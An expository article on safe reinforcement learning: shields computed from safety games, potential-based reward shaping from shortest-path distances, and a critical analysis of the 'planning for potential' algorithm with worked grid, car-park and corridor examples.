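# Computing Potentials for Safe Exploration from Shortest-Path Distances to Goal States

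## Safe exploration, shields and potentials

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the agent away from disastrous actions while it is still learning what its actions do. This requires outside knowledge, because otherwise the agent can learn that an action is disastrous only by taking it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) points out that the agent must also become good at its task, since it could usually stay safe by never moving.

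A small maze shows both parts of the difficulty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for research. Their lava task is a 9 × 9 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners and a line of lava between them that has a single gap. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt with a reward of zero. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. Each attempt lasts at most 324 steps, and the agent can earn no other reward.

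An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it will walk into the lava, probably many times. It will also seldom reach the goal, so nearly every attempt ends with zero reward and gives it no idea which way to go. These are separate problems, because an agent kept out of the lava can still wander for a very long time without finding the goal, and an agent guided toward the goal may walk straight into the lava.

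Shortest-path potentials address the second problem by reusing the map of safe states from the first. Anyone who has this map can also compute how many steps each state is from the goal, and give the agent a small bonus for reducing that distance.

### States, returns and Q-values

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward for each such step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its return, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

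A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Standard Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of these values. After each step it moves the entry for (s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', a'), which is the reward r just received plus the value of the best action in the next state s', discounted by γ. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, useful estimates therefore spread backwards from there, starting only after the agent first reaches it.

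### From a rule to a safety game

Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield as a component that blocks or replaces any action that would lead out of the safe states. To build one, a designer has to supply a formal rule about what may happen, called a specification, and a small model of the environment, called an abstraction.

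Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the controller switches the inlet valve, the valve has to keep its new setting for at least three seconds. They write this in linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus operators for time: X for "at the next step", G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The rule about closing the valve reads

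G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed for the two steps after that.

This is a safety specification, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. "The agent eventually reaches the goal" is a different kind of property, because the agent might still arrive however long it has taken so far. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, explains that enforcing progress, unlike enforcing safety, raises a problem of timing, because a shield may intervene too early when the agent might have reached the goal on its own.

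Standard algorithms translate the formula into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. Each combination of observation and action moves the automaton to a new state, and a violation moves it to an error state. For the tank, six ordinary states are enough to track how recently the valve changed. The abstraction is a second automaton, with one state for each litre of water level. It encodes an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second and, with the valve open, an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn to minimise. An abstraction may omit whatever the safety rule does not need, but for everything else it must allow any behaviour that is possible in the real environment.

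Pairing the 6 states with the 100 gives 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state and a "paradise" state for observations that contradict the abstraction, which gives a safety game with 602 states. At each turn the environment, treated as an opponent, picks the next observation, and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the play never enters the error state. The game has no probabilities, so an unlikely event counts as much as a likely one.

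### Finding the safe states

A car heading for a cliff can no longer stop in time once it passes some point well before the edge. An agent must therefore avoid many states that look harmless. Here, a safe state is one from which the agent can avoid every violation forever.

The computation starts with the set of bad states and works backwards. It adds every state in which the environment can answer any action of the agent with a move into the set, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. The safe states are those outside the final set. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, give the definition for games in which the two sides take turns. Attr_0 is the set of bad states. Attr_{i+1} contains Attr_i, every opponent position with at least one move into Attr_i, and every agent position whose moves all lead into Attr_i.

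The example is a variant of Nim. Two players take turns putting one or two balls into an urn, and whoever puts in the eighth and last ball loses. The agent moves first. It has lost if the urn holds eight balls after its move, so it is certain to lose if it has to move when the urn holds seven.

- Round 1 adds the positions where the opponent is to move at 5 or 6, since the opponent can bring the urn to 7.
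- Round 2 adds the agent to move at 4, since both of its moves lead to 5 or 6.
- Round 3 adds the opponent to move at 2 or 3.
- Round 4 adds the agent to move at 1.

After that nothing changes. The opening position, with an empty urn and the agent to move, remains, so the agent can always win. It puts in one ball on its first turn, then leaves 4 balls in the urn after its second turn and 7 after its third.

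The same calculation can also start with all the states that are not bad. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) describes an algorithm that does this, then repeatedly removes the states from which the agent cannot force the play to stay in the remaining set. Either way, the work grows in proportion to the size of the game graph. A graph with 602 states requires little computation, but game graphs can become enormous.

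In the water tank, the calculation shows that closing the valve at a level between 3 and 4 litres is unsafe. The valve must then stay closed for three seconds, and the agent cannot rule out an outflow of one litre per second. The level could therefore fall below 1 litre, which the specification automaton treats as a failure. The shield also prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

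### What the shield does during training

Once the safe states are known, the shield permits an action if every possible outcome is in the safe set and blocks it otherwise. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing the shield either before the agent, where it provides a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it replaces any unsafe choice with a permitted one. In the second arrangement, the agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

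Both arrangements interfere as little as the model allows. They block an action only if some environment behaviour consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation.

The shield has to stay on after training. If the designer penalizes each blocked action, the agent may learn to avoid such actions, but its final policy could still include some of them. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to learn to avoid them, because the shield always replaces them with harmless ones.

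Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a Pac-Man-like game, and the shielded agents learned better than the unshielded ones in all of them. But in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle, the only shielded variant that found the optimal path was the one in which the agent ranked three actions and was not penalized for corrections. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a second drone tries to ram a delivery drone. The shielded agent never crashed and needed a fraction of the training time. However, the hard part of that task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled, so there is no reason to expect the same gain in a large maze where the hard part is finding the exit. According to the review, a shield can also slow learning down, since experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent learn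 its task.

The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the abstraction marks a harmful state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. The worst-case view can also be too strict to be useful. If any gust of wind might push a drone into a wall, no action may be safe. The review addresses this problem with a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the agent can afterwards keep the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps below a threshold. In the review's demonstration with wind, a shield with a threshold of zero made the drone fly all the way around the building, and the final reward was lower than with thresholds of 3% or 5%.

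### Paying for progress

None of this identifies which of the permitted actions leads to the goal. Giving the agent a bonus for each step in the right direction is the obvious remedy, but it failed in a famous case. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried in 1998 to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on every lap.

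The cure is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. They then add to the reward of each step from s to s' the term

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. Ignoring the discount factor γ, it rewards the agent for a rise in potential and penalizes it by the same amount for an equal fall.

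What makes it work is a cancellation. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)).

In the expanded sum, γΦ(s_1) and γ²Φ(s_2) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0). The same cancellation, called telescoping, reduces the sum for a path of T steps to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

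Suppose γ = 0.9, the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, and an agent starts three steps away and walks straight there.

| Step | Φ(s) | Φ(s') | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

The last column adds up to 3, which is 0.9³ · 0 − (−3). An agent that instead spends its three steps going forward, back and forward again gets 1.2, −0.7 and 1.2. The discounted sum of these is 1.542, which matches the formula's 0.729 · (−2) + 3.

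A loop can earn some shaping reward. Many accounts say it earns none, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects. In the example, one step forward and one step back earn 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. But the agent is now back at the start, two steps later, so the shaping reward still to come on its way to the goal is worth only 0.81 · 3 = 2.43, and the total is still 3. Looping brings some of the shaping reward forward without changing its discounted sum, and it delays the real reward at the goal.

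Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, for any potential function, the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies. Klassen sets out a short proof that subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation defining the optimal Q-values. This gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task, so the optimal Q-values there are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which actions are best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any addition to the reward that isn't potential-based may change which policy is optimal.

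### Why the potential must be zero at the end

In practice, training runs in finite episodes, so the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can mislead the agent, using a state with two exits. One exit gives no reward and has potential 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, about 0.1.

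An earlier idea was to cancel only the shaping reward for the last step. The total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the state just before the exit, which can differ between exits in the same way. Grześ instead sets Φ to zero at the state where an episode ends, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does. A drawback is that, with negative potentials, a last step into lava also earns a shaping bonus.

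Researchers disagree about episodes that end only because time has run out. Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero there too, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at the time limit because the agent's last state is not a terminal one. The choice hardly matters in their maze, where γ = 0.99 and the limit is 324 steps, because the discounted potential of the last state is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 50 steps it could be 60%, and setting the potential to zero then looks like the better choice.

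### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains the effect of shaping more simply by comparing two Q-learners given the same sequence of experiences. The first starts with some table of Q-values and receives shaping rewards. The second starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives no shaping rewards.

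The first learner corrects its entry by a fraction of r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a). The second has no Φ in its reward, but its stored values are higher by Φ(s') at s' and by Φ(s) at s, so its correction is the same expression. The two tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s). Since that difference is equal for all actions in a state, any selection method that depends only on how the actions' values compare will work the same way for both learners. This is true of the common methods, which are taking the best action, taking the best with an occasional random one, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the gaps between values.

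A potential is an initial estimate of how good each state is. For a learner that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora advised writing the estimate into the table instead of using shaping. A neural network has no such table, so the shaping reward is the practical way to supply the estimate. Shaping and initialization also stop being equivalent if the potential changes during training, although Müller and Kudenko note that the optimal policy stays the same.

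The 1999 theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long the agent takes to find it, so it offers no protection against bad estimates. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time until the agent first finds a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Even a perfect potential can fail if the Q-table starts with unsuitable values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the true optimal values as its potential. The agent converged fast when the Q-table started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when every entry started at 1, or when every entry started at −1.

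The true values are still the natural target when choosing a potential. If every step gives a reward of -1, there is no discounting and moves always succeed, the value of a state is exactly minus its distance from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid in which moves succeeded with probability 0.8, and their potential was minus the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8. They could calculate this with simple arithmetic because the grid had no walls. With walls or lava in the way, finding the distance requires a search.

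### Counting steps backwards from the goal

The search is a breadth-first search run backwards from the goal. The goal gets distance 0. Every other state with an allowed step into the goal gets 1, every remaining state with an allowed step into a state numbered 1 gets 2, and so on. Each state is numbered only once, because the first number it gets is the smallest possible. One backward search covers all states, whereas a forward search would have to be repeated from each state.

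On a 3 × 3 grid with the centre forbidden, the start at the left and the goal at the right, the result is this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 (start) | forbidden | 0 (goal) |
| Bottom | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The start is 2 cells from the goal in a straight line, and the top left corner is about 2.2 cells away. A potential based on straight-line distance would therefore count the first step of the only route around the forbidden cell as a move away from the goal. The search avoids this error because it never goes through the forbidden cell.

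The shortest-path potential is Φ(s) = −d(s), where d(s) is the shortest-path distance from s to a goal state, as stored in the table. The potential is often divided by the start state's distance to keep the numbers small. A state that the search never reaches is a dead end. Its distance is infinite, which the shaping formula cannot use, so the designer has to assign it a low finite potential.

In this grid only the agent moves, but in a safety game the environment responds to every action, so "the number of steps to the goal" can mean two things. The cooperative distance is the number of steps the agent needs if the environment helps. The worst-case distance is the number of steps within which the agent can force its arrival whatever the environment does. The backward rounds from the Nim example give the worst-case distance if they start from the goal and the two players' roles are exchanged.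 *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) uses them this way to find the smallest number of steps within which a shield can guarantee to stop correcting the system it guards. An algorithm called planning for potential takes its distances from the safety game itself.

The small grid also shows what the shield and the potential each do. At the start, with γ = 0.9, a step up or down earns a shaping reward of 0.9 · (−3) + 4 = 1.3, while bumping into the left-hand wall earns 0.4, so the potential favours going around the centre. If the centre is lava and there is no shield, however, the fatal step to the right earns 4, more than any other move, because lava ends the episode and terminal states have potential zero. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards along the path to the goal also add up to 4, and only that path earns the real reward. A fully trained agent will therefore avoid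 the lava, but one that has just begun learning may step into it repeatedly, which is consistent with the theorem.

Only the shield prevents the step into the lava, by removing that action before the agent chooses. The potential then affects only the choice between moving up, moving down and moving into the wall. If the distances are wrong, the agent wastes time among safe cells, but if the map omits the lava, the agent can step into it and burn.

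The theorem on shaping also applies when a shield is in place. Alshiekh and colleagues show that an environment with a shield in it is itself a Markov decision process, so the usual convergence proofs carry over. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy that the shield permits unchanged. The argument requires that the agent see the shield's state as well as the environment's, and that the shield correct actions by the same rule throughout training.

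## Planning for potential: computing goal distances in a safety game

Planning for potential is a learning algorithm that takes its goal distances from the safety game that the shield already uses. Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues proposed it in *Planning for Potential* (2022) for tasks in which the safety rules make the goal harder to reach. Earlier work on shields had mostly used tasks in which unsafe actions also earn little reward, so blocking them steers the agent towards reward. Den Hengst points out in *Learning to Behave* (2023) that healthcare and finance are often different, because the forbidden behaviour may earn the most reward. A rule can then add steps to the shortest route to the goal, and the agent has to discover each added step by trial and error.

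The designer gives the algorithm a specification, an abstraction and a symbolic goal. All three use labels, which are true-or-false statements such as "the gate is open" or "the agent presses the button". A labelling function translates each real state and action into labels, so the abstraction can stay small even if the real state is a camera image. The symbolic goal is a set of labels that marks where the designer expects high reward. The agent reaches it when the labels of its current state and chosen action together include every label in the goal.

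The method doesn't require knowing the real reward function or how likely each outcome is. The program can detect when training produces a sequence of labels that the abstraction does not allow. In that case, den Hengst suggests refining the abstraction or handing control to a person.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Combine the specification and the abstraction into a safety game, and compute the shield.
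2. For each safe state of the game, find Δ, the smallest number of transitions in which the agent can reach the goal while staying safe.
3. Set Φ(state) = c(Δ(start) − Δ(state)), where c is a positive number.
4. At each training step, let the learner choose among the actions that the shield permits, and track the matching move in the game from state g to state g'.
5. Add γΦ(g') − Φ(g) to the real reward and update the policy.

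The difference Δ(start) − Δ(state) measures progress. It is positive for states nearer the goal than the start is and negative for states farther away. This is the shortest-path potential −d(s), multiplied by c and shifted so that the start gets zero.

### A car at a closed gate

Den Hengst illustrates the algorithm with a car that has to leave a car park through a gate. The state labels are "open", for the gate, and "inside", for the car. The agent can drive or press a button beside the gate. The specification is

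¬drive W open,

where W means "weak until". The car must not drive until the gate is open. Unlike the operator U, W also accepts a run in which the gate never opens, as long as the car never drives.

In the abstraction, pressing the button opens the gate and driving then takes the car outside. The goal is "not inside". Combining the abstraction with the rule gives four safe states and an error state. With c = 1, the safe states have these values:

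| Game state | Δ | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Gate closed (start) | 3 | 0 |
| Gate open | 2 | 1 |
| Gate open, after a second press | 2 | 1 |
| Car outside | 1 | 2 |

The third state exists because the automaton for the rule takes one step to register that the gate is open. The car is no nearer the exit in that state. No state in the game has distance 0, because the agent reaches a goal by taking an action. Even a car that is already outside has distance 1, since the agent must take one more action, of any kind, while "inside" is false.

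With γ = 0.95, the shaping rewards are:

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.95 · 1 − 0 = 0.95 |
| Press it again | 0.95 · 1 − 1 = −0.05 |
| Drive out | 0.95 · 2 − 1 = 0.90 |
| Take the last action outside | 0.95 · 2 − 2 = −0.10 |

The table omits driving at the closed gate because the shield removes that action. The second press loses only 0.05, but driving out would have earned 0.90, which gives the learner a clear difference between the two.

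The small penalty for a needless step grows with progress. After n steps of progress, a needless step gives a shaping reward of −0.05cn, and a step forward gives (0.95 − 0.05n)c. The reward for moving forward therefore falls to zero after 19 steps of progress, and from the 21st step on the agent is penalized for moving forward. Müller and Kudenko describe how, with discounting, positive potentials give a negative shaping reward for a small enough improvement. Moving forward still beats standing still by 0.95c. But a learner whose Q-values all start at zero will lower its value for such a step the first time it tries it, and will then prefer actions it has not tried.

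Dropping the shift and using −cΔ gives the agent a bonus for every forward step, but also for standing still and, when it is more than 19 steps from the goal, even for stepping away from it. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this limit from 19 steps to 99, which is the easier remedy in a large game.

### Computing the distances

Den Hengst's pseudocode finds Δ recursively by computing the distance of every successor state, taking the smallest and adding one. As printed, it cannot produce the distances in the car park. It runs through all combinations of labels and returns 1 as soon as one includes the goal, before checking whether the game allows that combination in the current state. Some combination always includes the goal, so for the car behind the closed gate, the procedure will at some point try the label "not inside" and return 1.

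The procedure also doesn't record which states it has visited. The agent can press the button repeatedly without changing the game state, so the recursion can loop forever. As written, the procedure therefore either returns 1 or never stops. If every state had distance 1, every potential would be zero and the shaping would have no effect.

This looks like a mistake in the write-up, since the worked example uses the right distances. A breadth-first search backwards from the goal transitions avoids both problems. Den Hengst allows any standard shortest-path algorithm in place of the recursion.

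Formally, Δ is the length of the shortest play that ends at the goal and that "a winning strategy" can produce. In a safety game, a strategy wins if it never breaks the rule. Pressing the button forever is therefore a winning strategy, but a car that follows it never gets out. The definition gives the distances in the table only if the agent may use any action that the shield permits.

The distance counts transitions in the game, which can be fewer than the agent's steps. If the game represents a whole corridor as one state, the potential is the same all along it. The agent then gets no guidance inside the corridor and, when Φ is positive, receives a penalty of (1 − γ)Φ for each step it spends there.

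### Choosing c

The number c sets how much reward one unit of progress is worth. Den Hengst requires only that c be positive, but adds that a suitable value can speed up learning when a neural network estimates the Q-values. There are two ways to find such a value.

A designer who can estimate the largest reward in the task, R_max, can set

c = R_max / Δ(start).

If leaving the car park earns 1, then c = 1/3 and the potentials are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The largest possible potential is R_max · (1 − 1/Δ(start)), which is always less than the reward at the goal.

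Müller and Kudenko's analysis shows why that is useful. They assume that the potential becomes zero when the episode ends, so the last step earns the real reward minus the potential of the state before it. If Q-values start at zero, the agent will favor repeating that step only if the result is positive. In the car park, c = 1/3 gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. With c = 1 it would be 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent's first successful exit would make it less likely to repeat that step. Further training would correct this, but slowly if the agent starts avoiding the exit.

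The other way is to estimate c during training. The program adds up the real rewards that the agent receives during each game transition, averages these sums and multiplies the average by −1. The aim is to offset the reward that the agent typically loses for each unit of progress. In den Hengst's illustration, an agent takes five steps with rewards −1, −1, −1, −1 and 20. The first three steps make up one game transition and the last two another, so the transitions have rewards of −3 and 19.

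Using only the first transition gives c = 3, which exactly offsets its negative total reward. Averaging both transitions gives 8, and multiplying by −1 gives c = −8, which would reward the agent for moving away from the goal. Den Hengst suggests first shifting all rewards to zero or below, but for a different reason, which is that tasks where most rewards are zero have no negative rewards to average. Subtracting 20 from each of the five rewards changes the two sums to −63 and −21, so c = 42. The R_max formula would give 20/2 = 10. One successful episode can therefore give estimates from 3 to 42, depending on details the method does not specify.

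Estimating c online also means that the potential changes while the agent learns. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the shaping reward must then be the new potential of the state the agent enters minus the old potential of the state it leaves. Suppose an agent has made two units of progress when c rises from 1 to 3. The shaping reward for its last step added a potential of 2 for the state it is now in. If the program uses the new c for both terms of the next reward, it subtracts 6 for that same state, and the terms no longer cancel. Updating c only between episodes avoids this error. A learner that stores old experiences for reuse should also recompute their shaping rewards, because they were computed with the old c.

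### What the theorems establish

Den Hengst proves that the best safe policy can never have higher Q-values than the best policy overall, because the safe policies are a subset of all policies. The proof does not depend on a goal, an abstraction or a particular kind of reward. It does not cover learning speed, so a shielded agent may still learn faster than an unshielded one.

Den Hengst uses distances to determine when the safe optimum is strictly worse. If the rules leave the distance from the start to the goal unchanged, a safe policy should do as well as an unsafe one. If they lengthen it, unsafe policies should do better. The car park could be either case, depending on what happens when a car drives at the closed gate. If the car just stops, the rule adds no steps, because the agent has to press the button anyway. If the car can smash through, the distance without the rule is 2, and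 the rule adds a step.

Two further theorems connect distances to Q-values in goal-based tasks, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and the episode ends at the goal. In these tasks, an action that reaches the goal immediately has a higher Q-value than any action that does not, because later rewards are discounted.

The other theorem covers actions that leave some distance to the goal. If one permitted action leads to a game state at distance n, and another leads to a game state at a larger distance m without reaching the goal, the first has the higher Q-value. An optimal agent needs n more steps after the first action, so its Q-value is γ^n, which is greater than γ^m. With γ = 0.95, the Q-value is 0.95 at distance 1 and 0.9025 at distance 2.

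This proof needs strong assumptions:

- The rule and the goal may mention only the agent's actions. If they also mention observations, the environment has a say in how the game proceeds, and the agent may need more than n steps.
- The agent must be able to carry out every permitted action wherever it is.
- Steps must not differ in cost. If they do, a single step that costs 5 is worse than two steps that cost 1 each.

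The car park violates the first assumption because "open" and "inside" are observations. Den Hengst argues that the link between distance and value should be useful more widely, for example when the symbolic goal is only a proxy for an area of high reward. This is a reasonable heuristic, but the theorem does not cover it.

### When the environment does not help

The Δ in planning for potential is a cooperative distance. It is the length of the luckiest safe route, however unlikely that route is.

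Suppose an agent can try a door that leads straight to the goal but opens only 10% of the time. If it stays shut, the agent is where it was and can try again. There is also a corridor that always leads to the goal in three steps. The cooperative distance is 1, because the door might open. The worst-case distance is 3, because an opponent would keep the door shut and cannot block the corridor. The expected distance, meaning the average number of steps under the best plan, is also 3, since trying the door until it opens takes ten steps on average. If the door opens more often, only the expected distance changes:

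| Chance that the door opens | Cooperative | Worst-case | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.1 |

Den Hengst acknowledges that the distances can be too optimistic, but replies that the agent will then seldom experience the lucky route, so the shaping will have little effect. The effect is stronger in the example. The first corridor state is two steps from the goal, so entering it moves the agent away from the goal by cooperative distance. If the agent starts in front of the door and c = 1, which is also what the R_max formula gives for a goal reward of 1, entering the corridor earns 0.95 · (−1) − 0 = −0.95, while a failed attempt at the door earns 0. The potential therefore penalizes the better route every time the agent tries it.

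Training can overcome this, but the true difference in value between the two choices is small. With γ = 0.95, taking the corridor is worth 0.95² = 0.9025, and trying the door once before taking the corridor is worth about 0.872. The learner has to detect this advantage of about 0.03 despite an initial penalty of 0.95. With worst-case distances, entering the corridor would give a reward of +0.95 from the start.

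Worst-case distances have the opposite fault. They still favour the corridor over the 90% door, although the door is almost three times as fast. If every move can fail, as in the grid that Ng and colleagues used, an opponent can make them all fail, so no state has a finite worst-case distance.

The expected distance is the best guide of the three, but it requires probabilities, which planning for potential assumes the designer does not have. The other two require only the game graph, so a designer could compute both and compare them. Where they are equal, the distance does not depend on chance. Large differences show the designer which probabilities are worth measuring.

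### Dead ends

The pseudocode initializes every state's distance to infinity and lowers it when a route to a goal is found. A dead end keeps its infinite distance and gets a potential of minus infinity. A diagram by den Hengst and colleagues includes such a state, with distance ∞ and progress −∞.

A potential of minus infinity does no harm if the state is unsafe, because the shield keeps the agent out. But a safe state can also be a dead end. If the car park had a side room with a door that locks behind the car, driving in would break no rule, and the shield would allow it. The agent would then receive a shaping reward of minus infinity. Its next step inside the room would give a reward of −∞ + ∞, which is undefined, and even one undefined number can ruin a neural network's weights.

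A finite substitute solves this, such as one more than the largest finite distance in the game. As an odd side effect, an agent stuck in the room receives a positive reward at every step. With a potential of −10 and γ = 0.95, this reward is 0.95 · (−10) + 10 = 0.5. These rewards gradually offset the penalty of 9.5 that the agent received on entering from a state with potential 0, as the cancellation requires, but someone who looks only at the rewards may think the agent is doing well.

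If the start state's distance to the goal is infinite, the formula for Φ breaks down everywhere. This is worth checking for before training, because it means that either the rules make the goal unreachable or the abstraction is wrong.

### What the learner can see

The shaping reward depends on the game state. The pseudocode tracks this state but updates the policy using only the real state, the action, the next real state and the shaped reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that guarantees for potentials over automaton states hold on an enlarged state space, where each state pairs a real state with an automaton state.

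A small example shows what can go wrong without the pair. A parked car must sound its horn before it drives off, so the shield allows only the horn at first and both actions afterwards. Driving off earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The real state is the car's position, which the horn doesn't change. But the distance to the goal is 2 before the horn and 1 after it, so the R_max formula gives c = 1/2 and potentials of 0 and 0.5 for the same position.

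Without shaping, a learner that sees only the position does well. It drives as soon as the shield permits, because driving is worth 1 and sounding the horn is worth 0.95. With the shaping rewards added and the potential set to zero at the end, driving earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The first use of the horn earns 0.95 · 0.5 = 0.475, plus the discounted value of what follows, 0.95 · 0.5, for a total of 0.95. The learner has only one table entry for the horn, which now exceeds the entry for driving, so after sounding the horn once, the learner prefers to sound it again.

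Each repeat earns −0.025 and slowly lowers the entry, until driving looks better again. In the next episode, the first use of the horn raises the entry again. If the agent always takes the action that looks best and the learning rate is small, it settles at about nine needless uses of the horn per episode and never improves. A learner that sees the game state has separate entries for the two situations. After the horn, it values driving at 0.5 and another use of the horn at 0.45, so it drives.

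The shaping rewards still cancel over each episode here, so a method that compares the total rewards of complete episodes would correctly choose to drive at once. Q-learning fails because it uses its own estimate for the next state and does not distinguish it as a different state.

Giving the learner the game state as an extra input solves this problem but requires a larger table or network. The extra input is unnecessary if the real state already contains the relevant history, as a conversation log might.

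### When the goal is wrong

Den Hengst writes that shaping preserves optimality even if the symbolic goal is incomplete or incorrect. A wrong goal doesn't affect safety, since the program computes the shield without using the goal. For the reward, the claim relies on the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, and in tasks that end it also requires the potential to be zero at the end. The pseudocode in the thesis and the shorter sketch by den Hengst and colleagues both apply the same formula to every step, including the last. An agent that finishes after T steps therefore keeps γ^T Φ(g_T), where g_T is the last game state, and a wrong goal makes this term largest in the wrong states.

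Take an agent in the middle of a corridor with an exit three steps away on each side. The left exit earns 1 and the right exit earns nothing. Reaching either one ends the episode. The designer mistakenly names the right exit as the goal. By the same counting as in the car park, the right exit has distance 1, the start has distance 4 and the left exit has distance 7, because the abstraction records only movement and so allows the agent to walk back. The R_max formula gives c = 1/4, so the potentials are 0.75 at the right exit, 0 at the start and −0.75 at the left exit. With γ = 0.95, the returns are:

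| | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| Real reward, discounted | 0.90 | 0 |
| Leftover potential, 0.95³ · Φ | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| Total without a reset | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Total with the last potential set to zero | 0.90 | 0 |

Without the reset, the best policy in the shaped task is to walk to the exit that gives no reward, so more training will not correct the behavior. This happens for any c above about 0.175, including the c = 1/4 given by the recommended formula. With the reset, the shaping rewards add up to zero on every route, and the agent learns to go left once it has found the reward there. The wrong goal then only delays learning, as intended.

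If the designer names the correct exit, the leftover helps the agent by adding 0.64 for going left. That may be why the omission is easy to miss in experiments with well-chosen goals. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, giving up the guarantee of an identical policy for a stronger effect on learning speed. Its complete procedure includes a later stage, absent from planning for potential, that restores convergence to the optimal policy.

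The fix takes one extra line of code, which replaces Φ(g') with zero on the last step of an episode. Grześ adds that the zero applies only to the state where that particular episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it. Giving every final state the same non-zero potential K would not be enough, because the leftover term γ^T K would still depend on how long the agent takes.

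## Planning for potential in a grid world and a banking chatbot

Den Hengst and colleagues tested the algorithm on two tasks in which the agent loses no reward for breaking the rules. One is a grid world small enough for a Q-table. The other is a chatbot that recommends bank products, which needs a neural network. Both tests include an ordinary agent that ignores the rules, a shielded agent without shaping, and shielded agents with shaping.

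### Four areas in a fixed order

The grid world comes from Alshiekh and colleagues, whose robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. They penalized every violation, so staying safe also increased the robot's reward. In den Hengst's version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for visiting four areas in order and 0 for everything else. Under the rules, it should avoid certain marked cells, but it receives no penalty for entering them.

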